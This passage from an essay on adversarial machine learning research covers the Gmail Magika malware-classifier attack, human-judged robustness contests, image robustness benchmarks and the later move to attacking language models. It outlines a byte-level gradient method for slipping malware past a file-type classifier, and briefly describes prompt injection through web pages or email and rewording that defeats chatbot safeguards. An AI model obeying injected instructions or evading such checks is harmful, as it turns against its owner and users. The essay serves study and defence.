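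This objection is more convincing for rare, carefully planned attacks than for spam and phishing. Defenders see huge numbers of spam emails and phishing pages, including many that got past at least one filter. If gradient attacks were common among them, someone would probably have noticed. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still cited a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

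Researchers can also argue that they should find weaknesses before criminals do. Raff and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They reason that as a company fixes its other weaknesses, an attack on its models will eventually become the easiest way in, so its long-term plans should at least include robustness. But this argument for studying attacks in advance applies equally to visible changes, inputs made from scratch and any other method an attacker could use.

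The best evidence that the research has practical value comes from Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examined how Gmail checks attachments for malware. A quick scan looks for known malicious files. Classifiers then identify the file type, and a scanner for that type examines the file more thoroughly. One classifier, a neural network called Magika, reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file.

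The team altered malicious files so that Magika would send them to the wrong specialised scanner, rather than trying to fool the scanners themselves. For example, they made Magika mistake a PDF for a Windows program. They adapted a gradient-based method that other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots so that it replaced individual bytes. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90 per cent of cases. With Google's permission, the team also sent altered files only to themselves and showed that the files could get through the entire Gmail system.

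They could compute gradients because Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using a model with the same parameters. This was a white-box attack on a working product, which the survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests is rarely possible. The team then developed a stronger version of Magika that kept some details secret, so that an attacker would have to build the attack on another model and hope it transferred. Even an attacker with ample resources then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Google has deployed this defence.

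The attack's 13 bytes are less than 1 per cent of what Magika reads, so it resembles a small-perturbation attack, but Nasr and colleagues explain that malware authors don't need to keep the number small. The team counted bytes to measure how fragile the model is and to make defences easier to compare. They also acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to harm a working system. Like Gilmer and colleagues in 2018, they explain this by saying that attackers usually have an easier way to get what they want.

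## What happened when researchers proposed other problems

Attackers have easier methods than small perturbations, and from 2018 several groups urged researchers to study those instead. How each proposal fared is a rough test of whether small perturbations became popular because they were convenient to study. If they did, alternatives that a computer can score should have spread, while those that need people to judge every attack should have stalled.

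### The 2018 recommendations

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to keep the standard rules and justify them by something other than security, or to work on security and begin with a threat. In their view, a security paper should name at least one real system, say what input the attacker starts from, and explain why the system's owner would accept any extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. They praised a spam project by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were misspelling the words that filters look for and designed a filter, though not a perfect one, to cope with it.

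Their background attack on handwritten digits, which defeated the leading defence every time, represented a more serious threat. Suppose someone wants to post humiliating pictures of a particular person on a social network and has to get past software that looks for prohibited pictures. This attacker can change anything as long as the person remains recognisable. For a digit, this means the attacker can change the background. A larger perturbation budget (ε) would not have stopped this attack, so a defender would need a different rule for which changes to defend against. The altered digits were so far from the originals that a budget large enough to cover them would also have covered pictures of other digits, for which the original label is wrong.

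Gilmer and colleagues admitted that no obvious formula exists for deciding whether a change preserves the content of a picture. As a short-term answer, they suggested defining families of changes that clearly do, training on some families and testing on the rest. They also recommended starting with attackers who apply such changes at random. Measuring accuracy against random changes does not require searching for the worst case, a step that had made many published scores wrong.

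They had no general recipe for handling attackers who build their inputs from scratch, such as spammers. They advised researchers to solve particular cases first, sometimes without changing the classifier. For instance, a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. This work requires knowledge of the application, which researchers don't need when they follow the standard rules.

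### The case for a simple problem

Other researchers argued that small perturbations were a problem worth solving whether or not criminals use them. According to *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, machine-learning experts usually know the difference between a research problem and a real-world threat, but journalists and policy specialists often miss it. The post also points out that a search for a model's mistakes doesn't need a human attacker. A company that tries thousands of inputs to see which get the most clicks may end up selecting ones that the model gets wrong.

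One reader replied that many papers never explain whether they are about a research problem or a practical one. The reader suggested that some researchers see small perturbations as a research problem but present them as a practical one because they think reviewers expect it.

Rando and colleagues make the most direct case for simple problems, arguing that if researchers can't make progress on a carefully limited, formal problem, they have little hope of solving a vaguer and harder one. Carlini, a co-author, makes a related point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a well-known picture of a cat that a network classifies as guacamole. He says nobody is going to carry out that attack, but it points to something fundamental about how these models behave.

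Carlini (2021) had also told researchers to move on, in slides for a talk titled *Attacks That Matter*. He wrote that they were now very good at generating adversarial examples and should attack real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, with realistic threat models. He noted that norm-limited changes do not matter for malware. He also wanted defence research to produce new knowledge even if the defence itself failed.

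The argument for simplicity is a good reason to study some simple problem, but not a reason to choose small perturbations over other simple problems, such as changes to the background of a handwritten digit. The argument also depends on whether solutions carry over to harder problems, which researchers can test.

### A contest with human judges

The most ambitious alternative was a contest with no limit on the size of a change. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed it two months after the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. Goodfellow was an author of both papers. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced the contest in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. They acknowledged that researchers could no longer copy labels from the original pictures, so people would have to label every attack.

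The organisers therefore chose a task on which people rarely disagree: telling birds from bicycles. It worked as follows:

- A defender submitted a model that could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or decline to answer. It had to get at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures right, so it couldn't simply decline every time.
- Attackers received the whole model and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including new photographs and computer-generated images.
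- A panel of people labelled each picture. If they all saw a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence was broken. One such picture was enough.
- The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and attackers would share the rest. The organisers had not yet decided the amount.

The need for human judges affected the other rules too. Each team could submit at most ten attacks a day, results came out weekly, and defenders could appeal against the panel's labels. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* (2018) describes a contest at NIPS in the same year that had a simpler routine. Its organisers tested every defence against the five best attacks and chose a new five every two weeks. They planned to finish in under five months.

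Before the bird-or-bicycle contest could begin, defenders had to beat a warm-up of 2,100 fixed attacks, of which 1,100 were small-perturbation attacks and 1,000 moved or rotated the picture. The contest's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the results. One ordinary network correctly classified all the untouched pictures and 92.2 per cent of the moved or rotated ones, but only 1.6 per cent of those altered under an L∞ limit and 4.0 per cent of those altered under an L2 limit. (Each score leaves out the fifth of the pictures on which a model may decline to answer.) In December 2019, a defence by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100 per cent on all of these tests.

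The organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, they wrote this in April 2020, and the contest's code was last changed on 17 September 2020. A December 2025 listing, Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, still gives the same date for the last change, so the full contest apparently never opened.

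This fits the explanation from convenience, because researchers completed the part that a computer could score, mostly small perturbations, and never started the part that needed human judges. But the organisers gave no reason for stopping, and other explanations are possible. The warm-up took 15 months, Tom Brown, the lead author, moved from Google to OpenAI, and the pandemic began just as the contest was due to launch. The organisers may also have doubted that any defence could last 90 days when a single picture that fooled it was enough to break it.

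### Other tests that a computer can score

Some alternatives avoided human judges by fixing the pictures or the kinds of change in advance. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog and other common kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an ordinary network misclassifies. Neither involves an attacker who responds to the model, so a researcher can score a model by running it on the pictures.

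A third benchmark, ImageNet-UA, still included an attacker. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) chose six kinds of attack that defenders were not supposed to use in training, much as Gilmer and colleagues had suggested. One limits the sum of all the changes to the pixels (the L1 norm), one warps the picture, and one alters its compressed JPEG form. The others add fog, snow or a patterned noise. Software adjusts each attack to cause mistakes, and light snow adjusted this way fooled networks more effectively than heavy random snow.

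The six attacks differ in strength, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with networks trained against the attack in question. For an attack A, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here Acc is the model's accuracy when the attack has strength εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved at that strength. A model that does as well as those specially trained networks scores 100. The overall result is the average over the six attacks. These are some of the results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes:

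| Training | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget of 4 brightness steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget of 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget of 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget of 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their figures nevertheless give some support to the hope that solving the simple problem would help with others. Training against small L∞ changes tripled the average score, from 14.0 to 42.3. Some carry-over was to be expected, because one of the six other attacks uses a norm on the pixels and the JPEG attack uses an L∞ limit on the compressed picture. Raising the training budget from 4 steps to 16 increased the score against L∞ attacks by 17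 points but lowered the average against the six others by almost 5, so a researcher who looked only at the L∞ score would have chosen the worse defence against the others.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A became common tests for new image models. The organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest added a column to their results for common kinds of image damage, and RobustBench ranks models on damaged pictures as well as on norm-limited attacks. A computer can also score ImageNet-UA, but that test did not become as common. It takes more work, since a full evaluation requires 36 attacks on the model, one for each combination of kind and strength. It also had little backing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid $2,351 towards the team's technology costs.

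The tests that were easiest to run therefore became the most popular, as the explanation from convenience predicts. But ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A also appeal to people who aren't interested in attackers and want a model that works in conditions such as fog. A fairer comparison would count only the papers that used each benchmark to study deliberate attacks.

Gilmer wanted researchers who studied attacks to also study changes such as fog. In Distill's 2019 discussion of fragile features, he and Dan Hendrycks, who helped create all three benchmarks, argued that small perturbations are one case of a wider weakness. Networks rely on superficial patterns in their training data and fail when those patterns change. Adversarial training replaces some of these patterns with others, and in one experiment it reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Gilmer and Hendrycks asked for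 harder and more varied tests. Ilyas's group agreed that norm-limited changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand, but said that their own work was meant to show that networks use patterns people cannot see.

Three years later, in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) made the same request. He wrote that most research still focused on bounded perturbations. He suspected that people find the problem captivating because it feels wrong for a model to make a clear mistake when the scene has hardly changed.

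Borji's alternative is as easy to write down as the standard problem. If f(x) is the model's answer and g(x) the correct one, an adversarial example is any altered picture x′ for which

$$g(x') = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne g(x).$$

The formula is short and has no norm or ε, but it is still inconvenient to use because a researcher has to know g(x′), the correct answer for the altered picture. Borji says that determining this answer may take human experts.

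### Attacks without a norm

Some researchers dropped the norm constraint. They recoloured parts of a photograph, changed textures, or used image generators to make larger alterations, and called the results unrestricted adversarial examples. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed this work and found that it often lacked the human checks it needed. They list three papers that did not evaluate the quality of their pictures and six that relied on automatic measures, which predict human judgement poorly. They also list seven that asked people, but in their view none did so rigorously enough.

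Fazlija and colleagues then ran their own study with 346 participants. They tested six attacks, three that change colours and three that use image generators, and people noticed the alterations from all six. At the pay they recommend, £9 an hour, the 18-minute sessions would cost about £930 in total. Most research groups can afford this, but recruiting people and checking that they are attentive takes much more effort than running a program. To save some of this effort, they tried a language model as a first check, and it consistently detected the altered pictures for four of the six attacks.

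The word "unrestricted" had also changed its meaning. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, an attacker could submit any clear picture. Fazlija and colleagues require an alteration that people don't notice. If R is a person's rating of how altered a picture looks and E stands for the average, the two averages may differ by no more than a small tolerance Δ:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta.$$

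They set Δ at 0.2. Their definition also leaves out pictures that an attacker makes from scratch, partly because it needs an original for comparison. It measures invisibility better than a norm does, but the attacker still has to start from a given picture and hide the change. This requirement makes the attacks harder to evaluate, so researchers can't have kept it for convenience. They seem to have inherited it from the earlier work on small perturbations.

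### The move to language models

Researchers did eventually turn to a very different problem. After chatbots became widely used, many of those who had studied image classifiers began to study attacks on language models, even though no norm describes a harmless change to a text. Leo Schwinn and colleagues compare the two fields in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*:

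| | Earlier research, mainly on images | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Clear, such as a wrong class | Unclear, because it depends on what the model should do |
| Limit on the attacker | Easy to work with but incomplete, such as a norm | None |
| Automated attacks | Generally reliable | Weak |
| Access to the model | Usually complete | Often only through a company's service |
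| Test method | Standard | Varies between papers |

Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without saying so, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test. Some researchers also try to build models that stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. An attacker who can do that has far more freedom than one who can only change an input. It also isn't always clear what should count as an attack. A chatbot may produce harmful text only because a user typed it and asked the chatbot to repeat it, which doesn't reveal a new weakness.

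Some problems with language models are precisely defined. For example, some attackers hide instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an AI assistant will follow them, and a program can check whether the assistant then sent a message that its owner had not asked for. But building a realistic set of tools and tasks for the test is difficult and expensive, so many researchers simulate the tools and use a language model as the judge.

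Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work could produce little real progress. They also present the opposite view, that the field is at last tackling real security problems. On that view, researchers could easily have invented a convenient version of the problem for language models, for example by letting an attacker add only a fixed number of words or make only a few changes to a sentence, but they mostly chose not to.

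Schwinn and colleagues want more of these simplified problems. They think researchers should test for narrow kinds of harm instead of trying to measure every kind at once. For example, researchers could test whether a model can be made to use slurs, which software can detect without a judge. They also suggest training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden phrase. Researchers could then compare automated attacks by how well they recover the key, knowing in advance that a successful input exists. They mean these problems to supplement more realistic work.

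They take seriously the main objection, which is that this could repeat what happened with images. Defences that did well against norm-limited attacks failed against simple changes of colour. People also found that a simple rewording of a request could defeat the safeguards of most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Researchers who studied only convenient problems might not have discovered it. Simplified tests may also leave out the filters and monitoring that companies place around a model, some of which work well.

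The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues think research on vague problems is worthwhile when the possible harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they too recommend formal problems with clear limits, such as norm-limited perturbations. They ask authors to say which of these purposes a paper serves, much as Gilmer and colleagues did in 2018.

The move to language models is the best evidence that convenience was not decisive, although researchers kept automatic scoring. The first studies searched a chatbot's replies for certain phrases, and later ones used another language model to score them. Both methods make mistakes, but they let researchers test thousands of replies without reading them. The bird-or-bicycle contest, which required human judges, never reached that scale. An automatic score, even a poor one, may matter more to the growth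 of a field than a precise limit on the attacker.

The technology had changed as well, so this was not a controlled comparison. Millions of people were using chatbots, the companies that made them wanted to know how to protect them, and anyone could try an attack by typing. Practical importance can't be the whole explanation either, because spam filters and malware detectors were already in wide use in 2014, when most of the new researchers chose to work on photographs. In both periods, researchers studied attacks on the kind of model that was getting the most attention in machine learning. In 2014 that was the image classifier, for which a norm was easy to apply.
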